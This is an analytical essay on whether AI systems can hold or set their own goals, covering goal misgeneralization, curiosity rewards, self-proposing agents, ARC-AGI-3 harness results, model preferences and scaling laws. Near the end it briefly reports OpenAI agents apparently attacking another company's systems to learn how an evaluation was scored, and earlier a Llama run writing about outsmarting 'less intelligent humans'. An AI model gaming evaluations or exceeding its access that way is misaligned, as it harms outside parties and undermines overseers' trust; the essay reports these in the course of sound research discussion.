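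Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent, such as a network that has learned to run right, has a goal. They compare how probable the agent's sequence of moves, τ, would be if it were maximizing some reward, p_agent(τ), with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule, p_device(τ). If p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average, the behaviour counts as directed at a goal. They calculated this only for a simple grid world, because it is impractical for large networks. For CoinRun they relied on the agent's behaviour and on extra experiments, which fitted "move right" better than the rival explanation, "move to the wall".

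Other experiments in the same paper show that a reward can leave an agent's goal largely undetermined. One agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In training, "find yellow things" and "find lines" had fitted the reward equally well, so the preference for yellow came from something about the network. In another maze, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When given twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, treating keys as a goal in themselves although the spare ones were useless.

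The CoinRun failure is easy to fix once someone notices it. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels, without any information about reward there.

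The CoinRun agent's goal was therefore not the reward, the designers' aim or anybody's instruction, so the first premise is false as a general claim. But this doesn't help show that the agent sets its own goals, because it got its goal by an accident of training and can't compare running right with anything else it might do.

### The argument from living organisms

The best case for the argument doesn't depend on where goals come from or on whether systems pursue their rewards. It is about having something to lose. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, together with Jaeger's later paper, argue roughly as follows:

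1. To have a goal, a system must want something, and to want something it must have needs.
2. Organisms have needs because they constantly make and repair themselves. A cell's enzymes help to build its membrane, the membrane keeps the conditions inside the cell right, and the enzymes can't form properly without those conditions. If the process stops, the cell dies.
3. Things can therefore be good or bad for an organism. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, even if it has no thoughts or feelings.
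4. A program doesn't produce itself in this way, and its instructions, data and objective come from outside, so nothing matters to it.
5. Without anything that matters to it, a system can't tell which problems are worth solving or find new uses for things. It therefore can't be generally intelligent.

This answers the evolution reply, because although evolution shaped the bacterium, the bacterium is the one that starves. It also explains why adding a reward seems not to be enough, since a chess program that loses gets −1 but nothing bad happens to it. Jaeger and his colleagues are still developing these ideas. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) is about the kind of self-maintaining organization the second step describes. In a July 2026 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, Jaeger discusses the ability to judge which problems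 are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

The fourth step is open to challenge. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and says that researchers have long known how to do this in simple simulated worlds. But he argues that a simulation will always be incomplete, and that software is too separate from its hardware to have a body in the relevant sense, even inside a robot. Roli and colleagues also say that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organization. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's weights are such a history. This seems right, since two networks with different training will respond differently to the same input, but it doesn't show that anything is at stake for either network.

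The fifth step is weaker, because it makes a claim about what programs can do. Roli and colleagues note that an engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. They argue that a program can't work out the second use from the first unless someone has already given it the relevant facts and rules. That describes the planning software they discuss quite well, but a language model has no such list of facts and rules, and chatbots readily suggest odd uses for ordinary things. A tester would need an unpublished example and would have to check whether the suggestions work. Whether programs can find new uses for things is now a question for experiments, and proving that programs can't have needs won't settle it.

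A system can also have a stake or abilities without having both. The bacterium can't play chess but could die, while nothing is at stake for AlphaZero, which found new openings in Go. Jaeger says that organisms set their own goals, and that their primary goal is to stay alive. In the terms used here, staying alive is a value held for its own sake, since no organism, including the bacterium, picked it from a list of alternatives.

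The second premise of the original argument partly reflects a choice of definition. Jaeger's list of what general intelligence involves, which he takes from the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat, includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) instead defines general intelligence as "work on command", under which an obedient system can qualify.

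### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues defend almost the opposite view. They suggest that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward, and that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment could become a general intelligence. Their hypothesis differs from the older "reward hypothesis", which is that rewards can express any goal. They claim that pursuing a single goal can produce a whole range of abilities.

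Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose reward is having a full stomach. To stay full, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, predict future mess from what people say, and persuade small children to make less of it. Neither needs to choose its own goal. Silver and colleagues think many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so the exact choice may not matter much. They cite AlphaZero as evidence that a single reward can produce several abilities. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward for winning.

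Roitblat, the source of Jaeger's list, objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues keep asserting it without giving specific evidence. This is largely fair, because we can describe any ability that helps a squirrel as serving its reward after the fact. Silver and colleagues also allow for learning algorithms that nobody has discovered, so the failure of a known algorithm wouldn't refute their claim. *Reward is not enough* (2022) objects instead that the thesis overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of rewards and punishments. It also argues that the complexities of intelligent behaviour are more than complications added to reward maximization.

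In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue against using a single number for reward and in favor of a list of numbers, one for each objective. If the kitchen robot gets 1 point for a clean plate and −20 for a broken one, someone has decided in advance that a breakage cancels out 20 clean plates. With separate numbers, that decision can be made later. Silver and colleagues had correctly noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but someone still has to choose the weights.

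Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks about designing reinforcement learners, an ability that the paper leaves out. People can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. An environment could reward this ability by giving an agent a reward equal to the score of the learners it builds. That might be very slow and expensive, but it isn't obviously impossible.

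The older paper about simulated animals, which Satinder Singh co-wrote, as he did *Reward is enough*, gives some reason to doubt that the choice of reward matters so little. In the experiment with food and water, the simplest reward, which was positive when the animal wasn't hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly, and adding a small penalty for thirst made a large difference. Q-learning will in theory find the best behaviour for its reward if it has unlimited time, but an animal has only one lifetime. A simple reward could therefore be enough in principle but make learning far too slow. Silver and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for newborn gazelles, which may have to run from a lion before they have had any chance to learn.

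### Which kind of "own goal" the argument needs

For a system, having its own goals can't mean having goals with no outside origin, because people don't have such goals either. It must also mean more than having a goal that differs from the training reward, because the CoinRun agent had one. A system may need to have something at stake for its life to matter to it, but nobody has shown that it needs this to do science or run a company.

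The second premise is most plausible if it is about goals that a system sets for itself. We would expect a general intelligence to notice something worth doing that nobody had asked for, prefer it to the alternatives, and give it up if it turned out to be pointless. An employee who couldn't do this would need a manager to direct him on every new problem, however well he carried out orders.

Choosing between goals requires a standard of what is worth doing. If the system had to choose that standard too, it would need another standard to choose it by, and so on without end. People avoid this because they have some standards they didn't choose, such as a child's enjoyment of anything new. Engineers could give a machine such a standard by writing a reward, for instance one for finding things out. So even if a reinforcement learner's reward comes from outside, it may still be able to set its own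 goals.

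## Experiments in which systems find or choose goals

Since the early 1990s, researchers have designed rewards for finding things out. They call this intrinsic motivation, because the learner computes the reward from its own state, such as how wrong its last prediction was, rather than from success at an outside task. In later experiments, some systems propose their own tasks, some have to work out a goal that nobody states, and a few run with no task at all. People still made many of the decisions in all of these experiments, though not always the same ones.

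### Curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. Besides the network that chooses actions, the agent has a second one that predicts its next observation. The reward is

rₜ₊₁ = ‖φ̂ₜ₊₁ − φₜ₊₁‖²,

where φₜ₊₁ is a list of numbers representing what the agent observes next and φ̂ₜ₊₁ is the prediction. Suppose the lists have only two numbers. In a new room the agent predicts (0.2, 0.9) and gets (0.5, 0.5), so the reward is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After a few visits it predicts (0.4, 0.6), and the reward drops to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Going somewhere else now pays better. V-JEPA's "surprise" is almost the same number, except that V-JEPA gets no reward for it.

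Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 games and simulated environments with curiosity as their only reward. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. It received no reward for advancing or staying alive, but the unfamiliar parts of the game lie further on, and dying sends Mario back to a start that the agent already predicts well. Curiosity works here partly because game designers put new things behind difficult obstacles. In other settings, the same reward might teach unwanted behavior, such as a kitchen robot dropping plates.

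The best-known failure of this method is the noisy television problem. If a screen in the agent's world shows random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps being rewarded and may stay in front of the screen. Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent then took much longer to learn the way to the end of the maze.

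Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the first researchers to work on artificial curiosity, proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to reward improvement in the predictions and not the error itself:

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error recently.

Some invented numbers show the difference:

| What the agent watches | Error a while ago | Error recently | Error reward | Progress reward |
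|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static on a screen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A familiar corridor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A new room | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error goes to the television, but it goes to the new room if it is rewarded for improving its predictions. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tried a version of the second reward on a robot dog lying on a baby's play mat, with objects it could bite or hit. The robot concentrated on one kind of activity for a while, then moved on to others as its predictions stopped improving.

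Progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare its errors at the same activity over time, which requires a way to decide what counts as the same activity. The agent is also rewarded as much for progress at something useless as for progress at something useful. In both methods, engineers write the reward formula and usually choose how to represent the observations. The reward gives the agent a reason to explore, but the agent need not be aiming at any particular outcome.

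### Agents that propose their own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) survey a more ambitious kind of system in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In their definition, a goal has two parts: a description that the agent can use as an input, and a function that determines how well an outcome meets it. A typical agent repeats this loop:

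1. It proposes a goal, such as getting the blue block onto the red one. It may prefer goals at which it has recently been improving.
2. It attempts the goal, using a network that receives both the current observation and the goal.
3. It judges the result with the function that belongs to the goal.
4. It stores the attempt, trains on it, and updates its record of which goals it is getting better at.

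A failed attempt is also useful. If the agent tried to put a block on the left of the table but the block landed on the right, the agent can relabel the attempt as a successful example of putting a block on the right.

Such an agent can fail at something it picked for itself, unlike an agent that only follows prediction error. But engineers often supply the whole list of possible goals, such as every position a block can have. A 2020 system called IMAGINE loosened this restriction, though it still depended on language supplied from outside. A simulated partner described what the agent had just done, and the agent recombined the words into descriptions of things it had never done, then tried to achieve them.

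Large language models made proposing goals much easier. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make things from them. GPT-4 received a written description of the player's surroundings and possessions, suggested the next task, wrote a program to carry it out and revised the program after errors. Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete, and if it was, Voyager saved the program in a library for later use. In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. When the researchers had tasks chosen at random instead, the number of items fell by 93%.

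The choice of tasks mattered a great deal, but the prompt had already given GPT-4 the ultimate goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. Collecting wood to make a pickaxe was a step towards that goal. GPT-4 had also been trained on web text about Minecraft, which includes many guides to what to make next.

### A model that writes its own training problems

Unlike Voyager, whose weights never changed, *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a language model on problems that the same model writes. The problems are all about short computer programs. The model has to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

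To propose a problem of the first two kinds, the model looks at a few stored examples and writes a new program with an input. Software then runs the program and stores it only if it works, does nothing unsafe and gives the same output every time. The last condition excludes programs that return random numbers, the programming equivalent of a noisy television, because nobody could learn to predict their output. For the third kind, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description, and the software computes the outputs.

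The model then tries to solve the problems. A correct solution earns 1. The reward for proposing a problem depends on the share p of several attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for proposing a problem that it solves in one of eight attempts, 0.25 for one that it solves in six of eight, and zero for one that it always or never solves. This formula encourages the model to propose problems it can only just solve, which is also the idea behind learning progress.

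Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average across coding and mathematics tests. The 7-billion-weight version gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on code. People wrote none of the practice problems, so this is good evidence that a system can extend its own training in a useful direction. However, the researchers defined the rewards and the three kinds of problem, so the model could not choose to work on a subject other than programming. It had also been trained beforehand on an enormous amount of human text and code.

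In one run, a Llama model produced a passage about wanting to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans", which the researchers flagged as a safety concern. But the model was instructed to create challenging problems and rewarded for them, so one such passage isn't much evidence that it was pursuing anything else.

Outside programming, checking whether an agent has achieved a goal is harder. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on the language model Gemini, that acts in three-dimensional games and in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. In a new world, a Gemini model gives SIMA 2 tasks and estimates how well it did them. The attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. According to the paper, SIMA 2 can improve in new environments "based entirely on self-generated experience".

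When SIMA 2 launched, TechCrunch reported that the first SIMA had completed 31% of complex tasks, against 71% for people, and that SIMA 2 roughly doubled that performance. People set these tasks, so the figures measure how well SIMA 2 follows instructions, not whether it chooses good goals. Its self-training also depends on Gemini's judgement, so if Gemini wrongly counts a half-built shelter as finished, SIMA 2 will learn to leave shelters unfinished. Because SIMA 2 has to respond quickly, it also has only a short memory of its interactions, which would make it hard to pursue any goal for long.

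### ARC-AGI-3 and the goal nobody states

In all these systems, the agent gets some indication of what counts as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that withhold this information until the player wins. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built them. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. It can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any square, and nothing on the screen changes until it acts. The games have no instructions, words or familiar symbols, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what ends the level. The first level of each game is easy, so that players can discover the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

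The score depends on efficiency. If people need h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h / a)² on that level, up to a cap that limits the advantage from beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

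The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. The human action counts come only from people who completed the level, so they set a stricter standard than the average participant's performance.

Around the release in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technology blog Noqta, Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. In July, the foundation recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

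The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses long histories so that they still fit. The difference between them was often larger than the difference between thinking hard and hardly thinking:

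| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts everything it works out into its reply, which carries over to the next turn.

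OpenAI had complained about the lost reasoning before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress between the models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not.

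ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future strong AI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter result seems more relevant to whether Astra can work out an unstated goal. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and losing that memory every turn would seriously handicap anyone. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike some earlier harnesses that researchers built after seeing a few of the public games. One of those raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

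With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need far more exploration than people. Astra's notes recorded object positions, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned moves in shorthand, so it evidently did more than try buttons until something worked.

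Training on similar games may explain part of the score. A company could have a model write millions of look-alike puzzles and train on the solutions, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right code for the colours in those tests, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such training but can't remove it.

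Prior knowledge helps people too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) recorded people's thoughts as they played. It found that both people and language models guess some of the rules before seeing them in action, by comparing the game with familiar things. It proposes new games whose rules contradict such expectations, and others in which the player has to build useful components before reaching the goal.

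In ARC-AGI-3, Astra found goals that someone else had hidden, which is a different ability from deciding what is worth doing. It is still a valuable ability, and anyone who had argued in March that current methods couldn't produce it would have been wrong within six months. The designers describe ARC-AGI-3 as a test of goal-setting, in which an agent decides what to aim for using "its own intrinsic drive" and cues from the game. But the official prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", and each level has exactly one way of winning. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed, closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

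### Exploring without knowing the goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) presents AutumnBench, a test built by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions. It has 43 small grid worlds, with subjects such as growing plants or building sandcastles. The player first explores a world without any reward and can restart it at any time, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that there is something to win. The player then gets one of three challenges in a changed version of that world: fill in the hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a particular state. Each world has all three challenges, for a total of 129 problems.

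According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the researchers tested 517 people and three 2025 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored 0.935 out of 1, and the models scored much lower. The human score is somewhat flattering, because it uses the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem to represent a person who was paying attention. Random moves reached the goal in the planning problems within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time, so reaching it doesn't always show that a player understood the world.

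People and models explored differently. People restarted on about one action in eight and did nothing on about as many. Both can be good experiments, because waiting shows what the world does by itself and restarting lets a player repeat a situation with one thing changed. About 98% of Claude 4 Sonnet's actions were clicks and movements. The models also tended to keep the rules they had inferred during exploration, even when the later challenge contradicted them.

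In the exploration phase, nobody tells the player what to investigate next, so each small experiment is a goal that the player picks. But the researchers decided that the player should learn about this world, and they provide a tutorial or a written description of the procedure beforehand. These results are also a year old. The 2025 models were poor experimenters, but Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to achieve without choosing informative actions. AutumnBench could test this directly, because players have nothing to win while exploring.

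### Agents with no task

A language model can also run with no task at all. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone* (2025) describes a program that keeps calling a model in a loop, gives it a lasting memory and feeds its earlier output back to it. The loop is needed because a language model produces text only when software runs it. In 18 runs with six models from four companies, the agents either carried out projects over many rounds, ran small studies of their own thinking, or wrote philosophical reflections on what they were. Several models did the same kind of thing in every run.

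In Anthropic's 2025 tests, when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, they usually turned to the nature of consciousness and often ended up expressing gratitude and using spiritual language. These results show that a model without instructions doesn't simply produce random text.

The agents that carried out projects come closest to setting goals for themselves, because nobody had assigned the projects. But the set-up suggested much of what to do. The models were told that they were autonomous agents with a memory and no task, and their training text contains many examples, from science fiction and essays about AI, of what such a character does next. Developers also train models to be helpful and thoughtful, which could produce both the projects and the reflections. Each model had only three runs, so even if it behaved the same way in all of them, the wording of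 the one prompt could be part of the reason.

Unrequested actions need a different explanation when the agent has a task. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents appeared to have attacked another company's systems in July mainly to learn how the evaluation they were taking was scored. This looks like a step towards a goal they were given rather than one they set themselves.

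### Do models have stable preferences?

To choose between goals, a system needs preferences, and they should at least be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three choices among A, B and C can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. More capable models were generally more consistent.

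Consistent answers don't require anything we would call wanting. Someone who ranks holiday destinations by the number of letters in their names will never produce a cycle, even though he may not care where he goes. A language model could likewise rank outcomes by how favourably its training text describes them. The test also forces a choice, so it can't easily distinguish a weak preference from none.

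*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how a survey presents its questions can change the values a model appears to have. This is a more serious problem than the fact that the model's preferences come from training, since people's preferences come from outside too. If a model prefers A under one prompt and B under an equivalent one, it is unclear which preference would guide it in choosing a project.

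Behaviour is a better test of a model's preferences than a questionnaire, especially when the model must give something up to follow them. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment where they could read messages on those topics. They varied the costs and rewards of going to each place. Stated preferences and behaviour often matched, more closely in some models than in others. On a separate questionnaire about well-being, the models' answers changed with small changes to the prompt.

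Nobody has yet combined these methods in a convincing test of self-set goals. Such a test could leave a model without a task under many different prompts and check whether it returns to the same sort of project. Researchers could then interrupt the project, make it harder, or show the model that someone else has already finished it. A system that chose the project because it seemed worth doing should resume it after an interruption, accept some extra difficulty, and drop it once the result already exists. A system that is only continuing a story about an autonomous agent might do the same, but only as long as the prompt fits the story.

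## Whether more data and computing supply what is missing

Systems have improved on most of the tests described above while companies have trained larger networks on more data. According to the method premise, continuing to do this, with small changes, will still fall short of what a child has. Someone who accepts that today's models lose track of a hidden ball may still reject this premise, expecting the next few models to keep track of it.

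### Percepts and concepts

In 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that if strong AI arrives in less than about a hundred years, it will be because of a conceptual breakthrough and not just larger versions of existing networks. She counted neural networks themselves and backpropagation as major advances, and new network designs, such as the convolutional networks used for images, as minor ones. She thought strong AI was very unlikely to come without at least some minor advances.

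Her argument begins with general statements such as "All men are mortal." Unlike "Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal," which joins two facts about individuals, this statement covers every man, so anyone who accepts it can deduce that a man they have never met is mortal. A learner that has seen 999 mortal men can predict that the next one will probably be mortal too. But to work out how probable it is that all men are mortal, the learner has to know which things in the world are men.

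A learner whose only data are pictures of 64 × 64 pixels can group pictures that resemble each other, such as those that look roughly like a stick figure. Constantin calls such a group a percept. If a new camera then supplies pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, none of them belongs to the old group, and what the learner knew about the group no longer applies to anything. A person's idea of a man still applies after the camera changes. Constantin uses the word "concept" for an idea that keeps working when the raw data change, and she thought nobody knew how to build one into a learning program.

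She then argued that neural networks did not help. A network is a simplified version of a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to its possible weights and revises them as data come in. Nobody knew how to make such models give coherent probabilities to general statements, so nobody knew how to make networks do it either. She allowed that the simplicity of networks might make the problem easier. The remaining hope was that a large network would form concepts without anyone understanding how. For example, a robot learning to cross a room might come to represent chairs and tables, and even the rule that dropped objects fall.

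Constantin doubted that more data and computing would supply what deep learning lacks. She argued that networks recognised images well partly because their designers had built in knowledge about images, such as that they are mostly smooth. She also drew a comparison with medicine, where larger drug-screening programmes had not reliably produced more successful drugs.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that training is unlikely to do something because nobody knows how to do it. Nobody could write down a rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but networks learned to separate them. Built-in knowledge of images helped, but it included nothing about cats. People also don't assign coherent probabilities to every general statement, so human-level intelligence can't require that.

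Later evidence bears most directly on her doubt that concepts form unaided. Researchers have found the positions of objects in the internal values of small models, and V-JEPA learned some object permanence from video. These results suggest the models do more than group similar pictures. But her own test is whether knowledge survives a change in the raw data, and results on it are mixed. GPT-4V could take another viewpoint when given a layout as typed characters, but did little better than guessing when given a picture. Many models counted four legs on a five-legged cat.

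The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a stricter version of the test. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, he points out that a two-year-old who sees a single drawing of a giraffe will afterwards recognise a photograph, a stuffed toy or the live animal. Today's multimodal models recognise giraffes in all these forms, but they were trained on many examples, so a fair test would need an animal absent from their training data.

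### What scaling laws promise

The case for scale rests on a regularity that researchers have measured many times. As a language model and its training text grow, its average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one such curve in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. This is what the formula gives for a model of the size DeepMind built, and for one with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text:

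| | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion weights, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable part | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Error from limited data | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The larger model takes about 100 times as much computing to train. The typical probability it assigns to the right token is 16.4% (e^−1.81), compared with 14.4% (e^−1.94) for the smaller model.

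Even a fall this small can include a large gain in a particular ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose understanding hidden objects matters for one token in 10,000, and a model that acquires it raises the probability of those tokens from 50% to 99%. Its loss falls by ln(0.99 / 0.50) / 10,000, or about 0.00007, which is too little to notice in a total fall of 0.12. We therefore can't use the law to predict when or whether a particular ability will appear.

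Supporters of scaling also argue that once a small model has lowered its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can improve further only by picking up subtler regularities, many of which exist because of how the world works. This is plausible, and it fits the rise in scores on Winograd schemas. But it applies only to what helps predict the training data, so a network trained on captions gains little by learning exactly where two lines cross, however large it is.

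The other main argument for scale is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs. He argued that this helps at first, but progress then stalls, and general methods that use more computing eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. If he is right, critics who want to build in a child's intuitive physics are likely to be disappointed.

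But the lesson doesn't imply that present methods are the general ones that will win. More computing became useful because people had invented convolutional networks, backpropagation and reinforcement learning. Constantin could accept everything in Sutton's essay and still expect another invention to be necessary. In 2025, Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted whether language models were a good example of his lesson, since they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

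### How much a child sees

LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model, in his interview with Lex Fridman, is a reply to those who think text is enough. The arithmetic goes like this:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
- At 20 million bytes per second through the optic nerves, that makes about 10¹⁵ bytes.
- A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
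- The child has therefore received about 50 times as much data.

The hours are reasonable, since they come to 11 a day, but the rate is much less certain. In 2006 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 million bytes per second for two eyes. At that rate, the child is ahead by a factor of only 7. Training sets for language models have also grown. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which reduces the factor to 2.

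Even a large factor would not show that the missing knowledge comes through the eyes. Children born blind receive none of these bytes, yet they grow up with common sense. They evidently learn through touch and hearing much of what others learn through sight, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child can learn from them.

Some video models have already trained on more hours of video than a young child has spent awake. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) estimates that V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.73 million hours of video, over 100 times a four-year-old's waking life, though at much lower resolution than a child sees. The model still scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, which suggests that a large amount of video is not enough by itself.

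Su and colleagues tested whether the kind of video was the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, the children's head-camera recordings, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. In their test, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, a pixel-predicting network trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%. People scored 96.44%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

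Their results support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. When every model scores close to chance, a test can't show which training data are better. The dataset is also tiny. SAYCam's 472 hours equal about two months of waking experience for a newborn who is awake eight hours a day. Lake and colleagues report that two-month-olds already expect objects to persist, but infants start with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas the network started with random weights. Su and colleagues say that a larger dataset of the same kind might work.

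### Frostbite

The best-known comparison of learning speeds uses Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before the temperature reaches zero. DeepMind's DQN, a network trained by Q-learning, reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games in 2015, but it did badly on Frostbite, scoring less than 10% of what a professional player did. Lake and colleagues calculated that DQN had played the game for 924 hours, while the professional had practised for about two.

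Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score but still needed hundreds of hours. One scored below 3.5% after two hours and 46% after 231 hours, while random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors each beat the professional's average after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practising for at most 20 minutes.

Lake and colleagues were just as interested in what a player can do after learning the game. A person can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, narrowly beat a friend to avoid embarrassing them, or touch every ice floe exactly once. The DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals.

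A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human players brought years of experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch, so machines will also need rich prior knowledge to learn as fast.

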